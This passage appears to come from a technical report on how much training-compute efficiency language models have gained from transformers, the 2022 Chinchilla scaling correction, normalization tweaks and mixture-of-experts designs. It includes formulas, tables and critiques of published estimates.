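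Small tests can be misleading. HybridNorm was one of the two clear winners at 1.2 billion weights and 24 layers. But when Zhao and colleagues trained it three times with the same settings at 3 billion weights and 28 layers, every run collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They blame its post-norm feed-forward step, since post-norm is known to become unstable in deep models. If an old method collapses at the larger size, it never reaches the target loss, so the compute-equivalent gain from replacing it is undefined. A ratio of 1.87 from a tiny model could therefore badly understate the gain from pre-norm.

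This is a good reason to distrust small-scale figures for normalization, but it doesn't show that the total is large. Careful tuning might have prevented some of the collapses. A change that makes larger runs possible also lets developers use more compute, so its benefit may show up as growth in training compute instead of efficiency.

Recent changes to large open models are hard to judge for the same reason. Alibaba's Qwen researchers added a gate after attention, which reduces models' tendency to attend too much to the first token. Skarupke says it apparently improves models across the board for little extra compute. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the gate combined with query-key normalization scored 0.3 points above the baseline, which is within chance variation, while query-key normalization alone scored 0.5 points above. But their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time, and the gate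 may matter more for long inputs.

Newer designs also change the residual connections, the sums that carry each token's numbers from layer to layer. In 2026, the team behind the Kimi models proposed attention residuals, which let each layer vary how much it takes from each earlier layer. Zhao and colleagues found that this lowered scores by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion weights and 6.7 at 3 billion. None of the four residual designs they tried beat the baseline. The Kimi team reported its gains in a much larger mixture-of-experts model, so tests at 1 to 3 billion weights can't show whether attention residuals help only at larger scale or are another idea that fails outside its original codebase.

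### Do the gains get smaller over time?

In order of date, the gains measured in the ablations are 1.87×, 1.09×, 1.17× and 1.44×, so they do not decline steadily. Four figures are too few to establish a trend, and they measure how much each part helps in a modern model rather than in the models of its time.

The results from Zhao and colleagues cover later years, with every change tested against the same baseline. These are the six that scored clearly above it before the correction:

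| Change | Year | Benchmark gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key normalization | 2020 | 0.5 |
| Sandwich Norm (normalization before and after each step) | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Squared ReLU activation | 2022 | 0.5 |
| Selective Attention | 2024 | 0.4 |
| HybridNorm | 2025 | 0.7 |
| Softpick | 2025 | 0.9 |

The newest changes show the largest gains, but the differences are too small to rank the changes with confidence. The table also leaves out the newer proposals that failed.

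Evidence from adoption supports fishing-out more strongly. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues describe as the community standard in 2026 still uses SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and RMSNorm, the newest of which is from 2021. Researchers have kept finding changes of similar size, but few have become as widespread. This may be partly because changes from 2025 have had little time to spread.

Effort per refinement may have risen as well. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. That compute grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. The RMSNorm experiments used $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, more than three times as much as the transformer experiments, and the gain was 1.09×.

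If gains stay about the same size while the experiments behind them grow, each gain takes more compute, which is fishing-out in the sense of rising effort. But researchers may have run larger experiments because they had more chips, not because the ideas required them. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used. His figures also cover all kinds of innovation and leave out failed experiments, so we can't use them to tell how quickly the compute needed to find a better activation function or normalization has risen.

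## The move from recurrent networks to transformers, and gains that grow with scale

Together, refinements to a transformer's small parts reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7. Replacing recurrent networks with transformers saved much more, and experiments suggest that this saving grows as developers train with more compute. If so, the transformer, introduced in 2017, could account for most of the measured gain in efficiency, and that gain would have kept rising even if researchers had found little else.

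### How the two designs differ

Most of the recurrent networks that transformers replaced were LSTMs, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed number of values forward as its memory. At each token it updates that memory, $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \otimes c_{t-1} + i_t \otimes \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content, the gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old value to keep, and the gate $i_t$ sets how much new content to add. The model can use information from earlier in the text only if it survives all of these updates. A transformer instead keeps separate numbers for every earlier token, and attention can draw on any of them directly, but each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer.

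*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks (LSTMs) with transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones. Larger models also gained more from additional context, which could be why the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

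Transformers can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls this the transformer's key benefit. A compute-equivalent gain doesn't include this benefit, because FLOP measure how many operations a model needs, not how quickly chips can do them. Ho and colleagues add that the transformer may have made it easier to use more compute, which the measure would also leave out.

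### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose the reducible loss of an old design falls with compute as $k_1 C^{-s_1}$, and that of a new design as $k_2 C^{-s_2}$. To match a new model trained with compute $C$, the old design needs an amount $C'$ for which $k_1 C'^{-s_1} = k_2 C^{-s_2}$. Solving for $C'$ and dividing by $C$ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/s_1} C^{\,s_2/s_1 - 1}$$

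If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. On a logarithmic plot of reducible loss against compute, the two designs' lines are then parallel. If $s_2$ is larger, the new design's line is steeper and the gain rises as a power of compute.

A small difference in slope has a large effect when compute grows by several orders of magnitude. With exponents of 0.070 and 0.093, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.1, and a 100,000-fold increase multiplies it by 44. If the smaller exponent were 0.065, the 100,000-fold increase would multiply the gain by about 140.

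### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues measured these slopes by training four kinds of model at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a transformer with the minor components of the 2017 design, a modern transformer, and a modern transformer trained with SGD, an older optimizer. The transformers had up to 29 million weights and the LSTMs up to 11.2 million. For each kind, they fitted a power law to the lowest reducible loss at each level of compute from $10^{16}$ FLOP upward.

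The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Under the transformer's fitted scaling law, lowering its loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 27 times as much compute. Together, these figures imply that the same improvement takes an LSTM about 100 times as much compute.

The modern and 2017-style transformers had nearly the same slope, and changing the optimizer barely affected it. Of the changes tested, only the move from the LSTM to the transformer produced a gain that grew with compute.

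### Extending the curves to 2023

The leading models of 2023 used around $10^{22}$ FLOP on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues follow, far more than any of their own runs. They extended the fitted lines to that level and multiplied the gains from each source:

| Source | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and training text (2022) | 3.7× | 16% |
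| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two sources account for 88% of the total. The 352× applies to a transformer that follows the 2020 scaling advice, before it was corrected. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that transformer's performance from published scaling laws instead of training it. The 2.6× matches the product of the measured 1.33× for the small refinements and the 2× for mixture of experts that they took from other studies.

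The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues got by extending their yearly trend. Gundlach and colleagues leave out gains from better data and tokenizers, which could explain most of the difference. They cite rough figures of 3× for datasets and 1.6× for tokenizers, which would bring the total to about 16,000×.

This near-agreement only weakly supports the breakdown, because the 22,000× figure is so uncertain. At 1.5× a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval, nine years of progress would yield a gain of only about 40×. The match makes it plausible that a few scale-dependent gains produced most of the historical trend, but it can't confirm this, because both numbers are long extrapolations.

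The total has also halved between versions. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues reported gaps of 6.28× and 26× at the same two losses, a gain of 725× from the transformer by 2023, and a total of 6,930×. Both gaps are now larger, but the total probably fell because the gap now grows 3.7-fold between the two losses instead of 4.1-fold, and extrapolation magnifies this difference.

The 3,360× total is too uncertain to treat as a measurement. In their own sensitivity check, changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The result also depends on which point on the lines stays fixed when the slopes change, and another reasonable choice gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×.

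### What the transformer was worth in 2017

Published figures for the transformer's gain differ about as much. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2× in the first draft of their study, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×, and about 10× in the published version. Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with 60×, but they appear to have mixed up that estimate with a 61× gain that Ho and colleagues quote from earlier work. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found the 61× gain in 2020, when they compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent model on English-to-French translation.

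*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also uses translation results, taken from the original transformer paper. The best competing English-to-French model took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, 23 times as much as the smaller transformer's $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. A larger transformer about matched a combination of several competing models that had used 52 times as much compute. These comparisons give an estimated gain of 20× to 50×, though the upper figure may be too high because combining several models uses a lot of compute to raise a score.

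The low estimate from Ho and colleagues is poor evidence against a gain that grows with scale, because their formula nearly rules one out. They assumed that a transformer lowers reducible loss by the same percentage at every level of compute, which they estimated at 4.6%. The resulting gain rises only from 6.6× at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2× at $10^{25}$. Even if the true gain had risen from 10× to 1,000× across their dataset, the formula would have given roughly a single average.

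### The same models, growing or standing still

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Each year's model trains with more compute, in line with the roughly 4.2-fold yearly growth at leading laboratories.

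Compared with an LSTM, this series becomes about 63% more efficient each year, because the gap between the two designs widens with more compute. Compared with a dense transformer, which uses all of its weights for every token, the series has a constant 2× gain, and so a growth rate of zero, assuming that mixture of experts helps equally at every scale. Both growth rates are correct for their baselines, but only the zero reflects that nobody has improved the design.

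This is a serious problem for using the historical trend as evidence about whether improvements are getting harder to find. Anyone who divides the measured rise in efficiency by research effort will credit researchers with gains that came from buying chips. The same error affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion.

Holding compute fixed avoids much of the problem. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does this with the 2025 version of the figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold with compute rising as it did, and 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold improvement came from the switch to transformers.

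In the current figures, everything other than the transformer and the 2022 correction accounts for a 2.6× gain, or about 17% a year over the six years to 2023. That is below the roughly 30% a year Byrnes guessed for the core learning algorithm, and both rates are far below the historical baseline's gain of 2.8× a year.

### How reliable is the difference in slope?

The LSTM's slope is estimated from less than a tenfold range of compute. The fit begins at $10^{16}$ FLOP, and according to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs in the 2025 version all used less than $10^{17}$. The calculation extends the LSTM line by about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29× gap is probably an extrapolation, because on the fitted line the LSTM needs nearly $10^{18}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, apparently more than its largest run used.

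Poor tuning could also exaggerate the difference. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from a 2017 study of models with about 10 million weights, trained on small datasets where the main risk was memorizing the text. They did adapt the design. Turning off dropout, a safeguard against memorization, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and one layer beat two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried. But if the settings suit small LSTMs better than large ones, the LSTM's curve will be too flat, and the transformer's advantage will seem to grow faster than it does.

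The short passages of 128 tokens probably bias the result the other way, because LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. A test on longer text could show a larger advantage for the transformer, unless the extra compute that attention needs outweighs it. With biases in both directions, it is hard to say whether 352× is too high or too low.

Recurrence may not be what held the LSTM back. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers in the style of Meta's Llama 2 with xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network that can process training text in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, using up to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP on a single run. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute, across almost five orders of magnitude.

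Beck and colleagues trained most of these models on passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. xLSTM's recurrent step takes less, so the same compute can train a larger model. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and the Llama 2 design lacks newer methods for reducing the compute attention needs. Still, the study covers far larger models than the LSTM experiments. It suggests that the 352× is the transformer's gain over one old recurrent design, and that a better recurrent design can remove the disadvantage.

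Gains that grow with scale also can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scaling up an old idea could not have produced that improvement, and Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and their breakdown leaves out innovations made after 2023.

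### Rare large gains and the supply of ideas

If the breakdown is roughly right, progress before 2023 came mostly from two ideas, and many small improvements added little. This fits the view that transformer research has produced only small gains since the transformer itself. But large ideas are rare enough that a long gap between them could be chance. The LSTM dates from 1997, so twenty years passed before the transformer replaced it, and only nine have passed since. This comparison is less reassuring because far more people have worked on language models in those nine years than in the previous twenty.

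More compute may also make some ideas easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. In the small experiments, a similar mistake could have hidden most of the 7.9× gain. Growth in compute could therefore partly offset fishing-out. This is a reasonable inference from the transformer's history, but that history doesn't show how many similar ideas remain.

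A few candidates for gains that grow with scale have appeared since 2023. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that enlarging a model during training and adding a component called a boundary operator both make the scaling curve steeper. The researchers tuned a separate scaling recipe for each design, because settings that scale badly can make a good design's slope look worse. They also studied looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. When training repeated the same data, the best number of loops rose with compute, and adding loops worked better than adding weights.

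The same paper says that constant gains are more common than changes in slope, which matches the ablations of small components. But the new results show that researchers can still find ways to change the slope nine years after the transformer. It is much less certain how much these methods would save in the largest training runs, because a slight error in the slope would produce a larger error in the estimated savings as compute increases.

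## The correction of the scaling recipe in 2022

A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training text. Doubling the number of weights $N$ halves the number of training tokens $D$ the budget allows. Between 2020 and 2022, developers of the largest models mostly made them too big and trained them on too little text. Correcting this mistake is the second-largest gain in the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate the gain at 3.7× at 2023 levels of compute.

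### Two answers to the same question

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text as $C^{0.27}$. This implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that both exponents are close to 0.5. A developer with ten times the compute should then use 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens, keeping the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per weight. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per weight.

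Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. The better balance between model size and training data probably explains most of the improvement, but not necessarily all, since they also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the mix of training text.

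### What the imbalance cost GPT-3

The loss formula shows how much compute GPT-3 wasted. With constants from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, it is

$$L = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For GPT-3, the second term is 0.059 and the third is 0.132, so the loss is about 2.01. Most of the reducible loss came from too little text. In general, the cheapest way to reach a given loss satisfies

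$$\frac{p\,a}{N^{p}} = \frac{q\,b}{D^{q}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numerators and $p$ and $q$ the two exponents. At that point, moving a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Here the exponents are nearly equal, so the two terms should be nearly equal too. Splitting GPT-3's reducible loss of 0.191 into 0.098 and 0.093 gives a model with 41 billion weights and 777 billion tokens. It would need $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP instead of GPT-3's $3.15 \times 10^{23}$, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6×.

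GPT-3's gain depends heavily on the constants, and is 3.0× with those printed in the original paper. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the printed formula fits them badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them up. Undoing the rounding alone lowers the gain to 2.4×. The corrected fit also implies about 20 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale, instead of about 70. The lower figure agrees with the two other methods in the 2022 paper, so the paper's practical advice still holds.

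### How the gain grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues used the printed constants to calculate what a developer would lose by following the 2020 advice exactly. The two recipes do about equally well at $10^{19}$ FLOP, and the gap between them grows as compute increases. The table compares these results with the same calculation using the corrected constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, printed constants | Gain, corrected constants |
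|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7× | 2.3× |
| $10^{23}$ | 7× | 3.9× |
| $3.15 \times 10^{23}$, following the 2020 advice | 11× | 5.4× |
| $3.15 \times 10^{23}$, GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 3.0× | 1.6× |

The last two rows differ because OpenAI did not follow the advice exactly. Doing so at GPT-3's compute would have meant about 510 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers used. Ho and colleagues calculated the gain differently and got 1.75× for models of GPT-2's scale and 4× for Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights. A gain of 1.5× to 4× therefore seems more realistic for the models that developers trained than the 11× in the table. The 3.7× estimate is probably somewhat high for its level of compute.

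### Why the first answer was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended while the learning rate was still high, and their loss was higher than it would have been with a shorter schedule. Two later studies found that this contributed little to the disagreement.

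Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the 2020 setup and corrected it step by step, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2020 setup, recreated | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
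| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size.)

The last layer turns a token's final numbers into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count misses roughly 90% of the compute in the smallest models and 10% in the largest. This makes small models look much smaller than they are, and the best model size seems to rise faster with compute. The warm-up was a fixed 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was at least as long as the best training run. These models needed extra text to get past it. Kaplan's team also used batches of half a million tokens at every model size, so the best small runs had only a few hundred steps.

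Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the error to how Kaplan's team counted weights, which left out the embeddings, the weights that represent the vocabulary and token positions. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula, counted weights in the 2020 way over the 2020 range of sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million weights, and found an exponent of 0.49 with all weights counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Their simulation shows that the counting method alone could have produced the error. The step-by-step corrections are better evidence of what did produce it, because they come from real runs close to the 2020 settings. In those runs, correcting the count closes well under half of the gap.

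Kaplan's team had noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at around $10^{24}$ FLOP, not much more compute than Gopher later used. At that scale, the predicted loss was lower than a model could reach with as little text as their recipe called for. They concluded that the trends must break down by then, and speculated that transformers might reach their best possible performance there.

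This history partly supports Tadepalli's description of the correction as an easy gain, since training five tiny models could have pointed to it. But well-funded laboratories overlooked it for about two years, so an idea that takes little compute to test can still be found late. Other basic errors may remain in today's recipes.

### How much a better balance could still save

There is a strong case that this gain was a one-off, because the loss changes little near the best balance between model size and training tokens. By the corrected formula, a model twice the ideal size, trained on half the ideal number of tokens, has a reducible loss only 3% higher than a balanced model with the same compute. A balanced model could reach the same loss with about 16% less compute. Developers who are already within a factor of two of the ideal size therefore have little to gain from getting closer to it.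 The gains in the table grow with compute only because they are measured against the 2020 recipe.

However, the best recipe can change with the goal. The 2022 correction minimizes training compute, but developers also pay to run their models. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the examples of OLMo-7B, an open model trained on 17.5 times as many tokens as the 2022 recipe suggests, and Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on more than ten times as many.

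The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra training compute this takes. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, which took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A balanced model with the same predicted loss would have about 186 billion weights and need $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so Meta used 1.7 times as much training compute as necessary. But running a model takes about $2N$ operations per token, so the smaller model needs 62% fewer. After about 11 trillion tokens of use, the saving exceeds the extra training compute. These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond the 500 billion tokens it was fitted on, but they show why measuring compute-equivalent gain on training alone would make a sensible decision look like a step backwards.

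Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the loss formula to models that attempt each problem $k$ times:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}} + \frac{g}{k^{s}}, \qquad 6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{use}}$$

Here the loss measures how likely the model is to get at least one attempt right, and $g$ and $s$ are fitted constants. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same compute. The best model is therefore much smaller than the 2022 recipe suggests and is trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Roberts and colleagues then trained such models. They beat balanced ones at a range of fixed budgets for use, even after fine-tuning. All the models had fewer than a billion weights and were tested on simple tasks. The benefit also depends on being able to recognize the correct attempt, which is easier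 for a mathematics problem with a known answer than for an essay.

### Recipes for reinforcement learning

Developers now face allocation questions that hardly existed in 2022, such as how many experts to use in a mixture-of-experts model and how much compute to spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess because it let them train many small models and check every move. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A laboratory that kept its old share while its budget grew would repeat the kind of mistake made in 2020, though the right share for its models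 can't be determined from chess models this small. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts to sample per problem during training also rises with the compute budget, then levels off.

The largest of these studies shows how much a recipe can matter. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to run reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics problems. They fitted the share of problems solved, $s$, with an S-shaped curve:

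$$s(C) = s_0 + \frac{s_{\max} - s_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{h}}$$

where $s_0$ is the starting score, $s_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half of the improvement has arrived, and $h$ the steepness. Most choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. A few changed the ceiling itself. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. For a target of 0.55, the compute-equivalent gain of that fix is therefore undefined.

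Recipe gains therefore did not end in 2022, but the later ones are hard to compare with the Chinchilla correction. They concern the compute needed to run models, success over several attempts, or scores after reinforcement learning, and none of these studies converts its results into pretraining compute. Developers can also adopt each recipe improvement only once, so the gains will continue only as long as developers keep adding new stages of training or new ways of using models. It is unclear whether finding these improvements is taking more compute. Khatri and colleagues needed about 4,000 GPU-hours to test a single choice, far more than training five tiny models takes, but the team that found the error in 2022 trained hundreds of models with up to 16 billion weights.

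## Mixture of experts: one gain or a continuing series?

Developers corrected the balance between model size and training text once, but they have reworked mixture of experts in almost every generation of large open models. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a single gain of 2× at every scale. In 2025, researchers at Ant Group found a gain of more than 7× that grows with compute. If they are right, expert layers have saved more compute than all the small refinements to the transformer combined.

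### One layer, step by step

The sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts layer are called experts. Each is a feed-forward network, and a router scores all of them for each token. The router is a matrix $W$ that turns a token's numbers $x$ into one score per expert, $s = Wx$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If $T$ is that set and $E_i$ is expert $i$, the output, in the form given in *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026), is

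$$o = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The first two experts run, and the layer adds their outputs with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two use no computation for this token. Many newer designs also have a shared expert, which processes every token.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought sparse layers of this kind into language models in 2017, and Google's Switch Transformer later simplified them by sending each token to a single expert. Newer models instead send each token to several small experts.

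DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, shows how much work this saves. It has 1.6 trillion weights, but only 49 billion of them are active for any one token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and runs six routed experts per token. It represents a token with 7,168 numbers, and each expert is a SwiGLU network with an inner width of 3,072. The three matrices of one expert therefore hold

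$$3 \times 7{,}168 \times 3{,}072 \approx 66 \text{ million weights}$$

All the experts together hold $61 \times 385 \times 66$ million weights, or 1.55 trillion. The seven experts that run in each layer together hold $61 \times 7 \times 66$ million across all layers, or 28 billion. The remaining 21 billion active weights are in attention and other parts that every token uses.

Training compute depends on the active weights. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ approximation. A dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would have needed 33 times as much compute to train on the same text. The dense model would probably have been better, so the ratio of total to active weights is not the compute-equivalent gain.

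### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then learn faster and the router scores them even higher, while others stay almost unused. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does.

The Switch Transformer's training loss included a penalty for uneven loads. A strong penalty evens out the loads but makes the model worse at predicting text, so later methods adjust the selection directly. The layer picks the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is a bias that the training program lowers for overused experts and raises for underused ones. DeepSeek-V3 changed each bias in fixed steps. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out that this makes the biases slow to respond when loads shift. DeepSeek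 kept the method for V4, with a slight penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the fixed steps with a calculation that *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls Quantile Balancing. K3 runs 16 of 896 routed experts per token, so each expert should receive about 1.8% of the tokens. The method uses an expert's scores across all the tokens in a batch to calculate the bias that would give it that share. Developers also have one fewer setting to tune.

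The compute-equivalent gain from better balancing is hard to estimate because much of its value comes from making other designs workable. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Ant Group study, found that poor balance makes the whole model worse and shifts the best design towards fewer, larger experts. The developers of A.X K1 chose larger experts for this reason, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Measuring small experts with a poor balancing method would therefore miss part of their benefit.

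### Why estimates range from 2× to more than 10×

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts, because it is hard to implement and measure in very small models. They estimated a gain of at most 2× from earlier comparisons. One, on image models, found slightly less than 2×, another suggested much less, and a third was noisy. Byrnes starts from the same 2× in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but allows 3× because a commenter told him that DeepSeek-V3 had refinements the older studies left out.

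Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion weights. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. They first worked out good learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models, so that neither was trained with settings chosen for the other. Then they varied one part of the expert layer at a time.

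The share of experts in use mattered most. Adding experts while keeping the work per token constant lowered loss at every compute budget, down to the lowest share tested, 0.8%. Expert size also mattered. Splitting experts into smaller ones helped up to a point, then made results worse. Having one shared expert was usually slightly better than having none, and the remaining choices also had little effect.

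With their fitted constants, the gain is approximately

$$\text{gain} = (A + 0.016)^{-h}$$

$$h = 0.0761\log_{10} C - 1.23 + 0.117\log_2 G - 0.0167(\log_2 G)^2$$

where $A$ is the share of experts that run, $C$ is training compute, and $G$ is granularity, twice the model's width divided by the inner width of one expert. The published formula doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but these reproduce its main result.

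The formula explains most of the disagreement. An older design that runs two of eight large experts has an $A$ of 25% and a $G$ of 2. At $10^{22}$ FLOP its gain is 2.1×, close to the figure Gundlach and colleagues use. Lowering the share of active experts to 3.1% raises the gain to 5.3×, and then splitting the experts until $G$ is 12 raises it to 7.2×. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately stopped at 2023, and 2× is reasonable for the designs that most older studies tested, but it is too low for the sparser models that followed.

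*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, a 2024 paper by Jakub Krajewski and colleagues, reported still larger gains. It found that a dense model could need more than ten times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts model, and that smaller experts always helped. Tian and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ. Krajewski's team used a sparser design, running one expert in 64 instead of one in 32, and did not test experts as small. It also used the same training settings at every scale, although the best settings change with scale.

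Some older results were too pessimistic about mixture-of-experts models. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that the models' advantage over dense models disappears beyond a certain scale. But Clark's team had trained every model on the same amount of text, and Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models do best with more text and fewer active weights. Mixture-of-experts models also learn more slowly at first and catch up later, so short training runs can make a good design look bad.

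Replacing Byrnes's 3× with the higher figure of 7× raises his upper limit for progress in the core learning algorithm from 9× to 21×. The gains may overlap, as the small refinements do, but an estimate that uses 2× or 3× probably understates how much architecture has improved since 2023.

### What the comparisons hold equal

Tian and colleagues checked their formula by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The compute figures below use the $6ND$ approximation.

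| | Dense model | Ling-mini-beta (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 6.1 billion | 17.5 billion |
| Active weights | 6.1 billion | 0.85 billion |
| Training compute | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $5.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |
| Average benchmark score | 44.0 | 45.5 |

The final losses differed by less than 0.01, so the saving in compute is about 7×. That is an average, and results varied widely between tasks. Ling-mini-beta scored 16 points higher on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, but 12 points lower on BBH, a reasoning test. A laboratory that judged the models mainly by BBH would have measured a much smaller gain.

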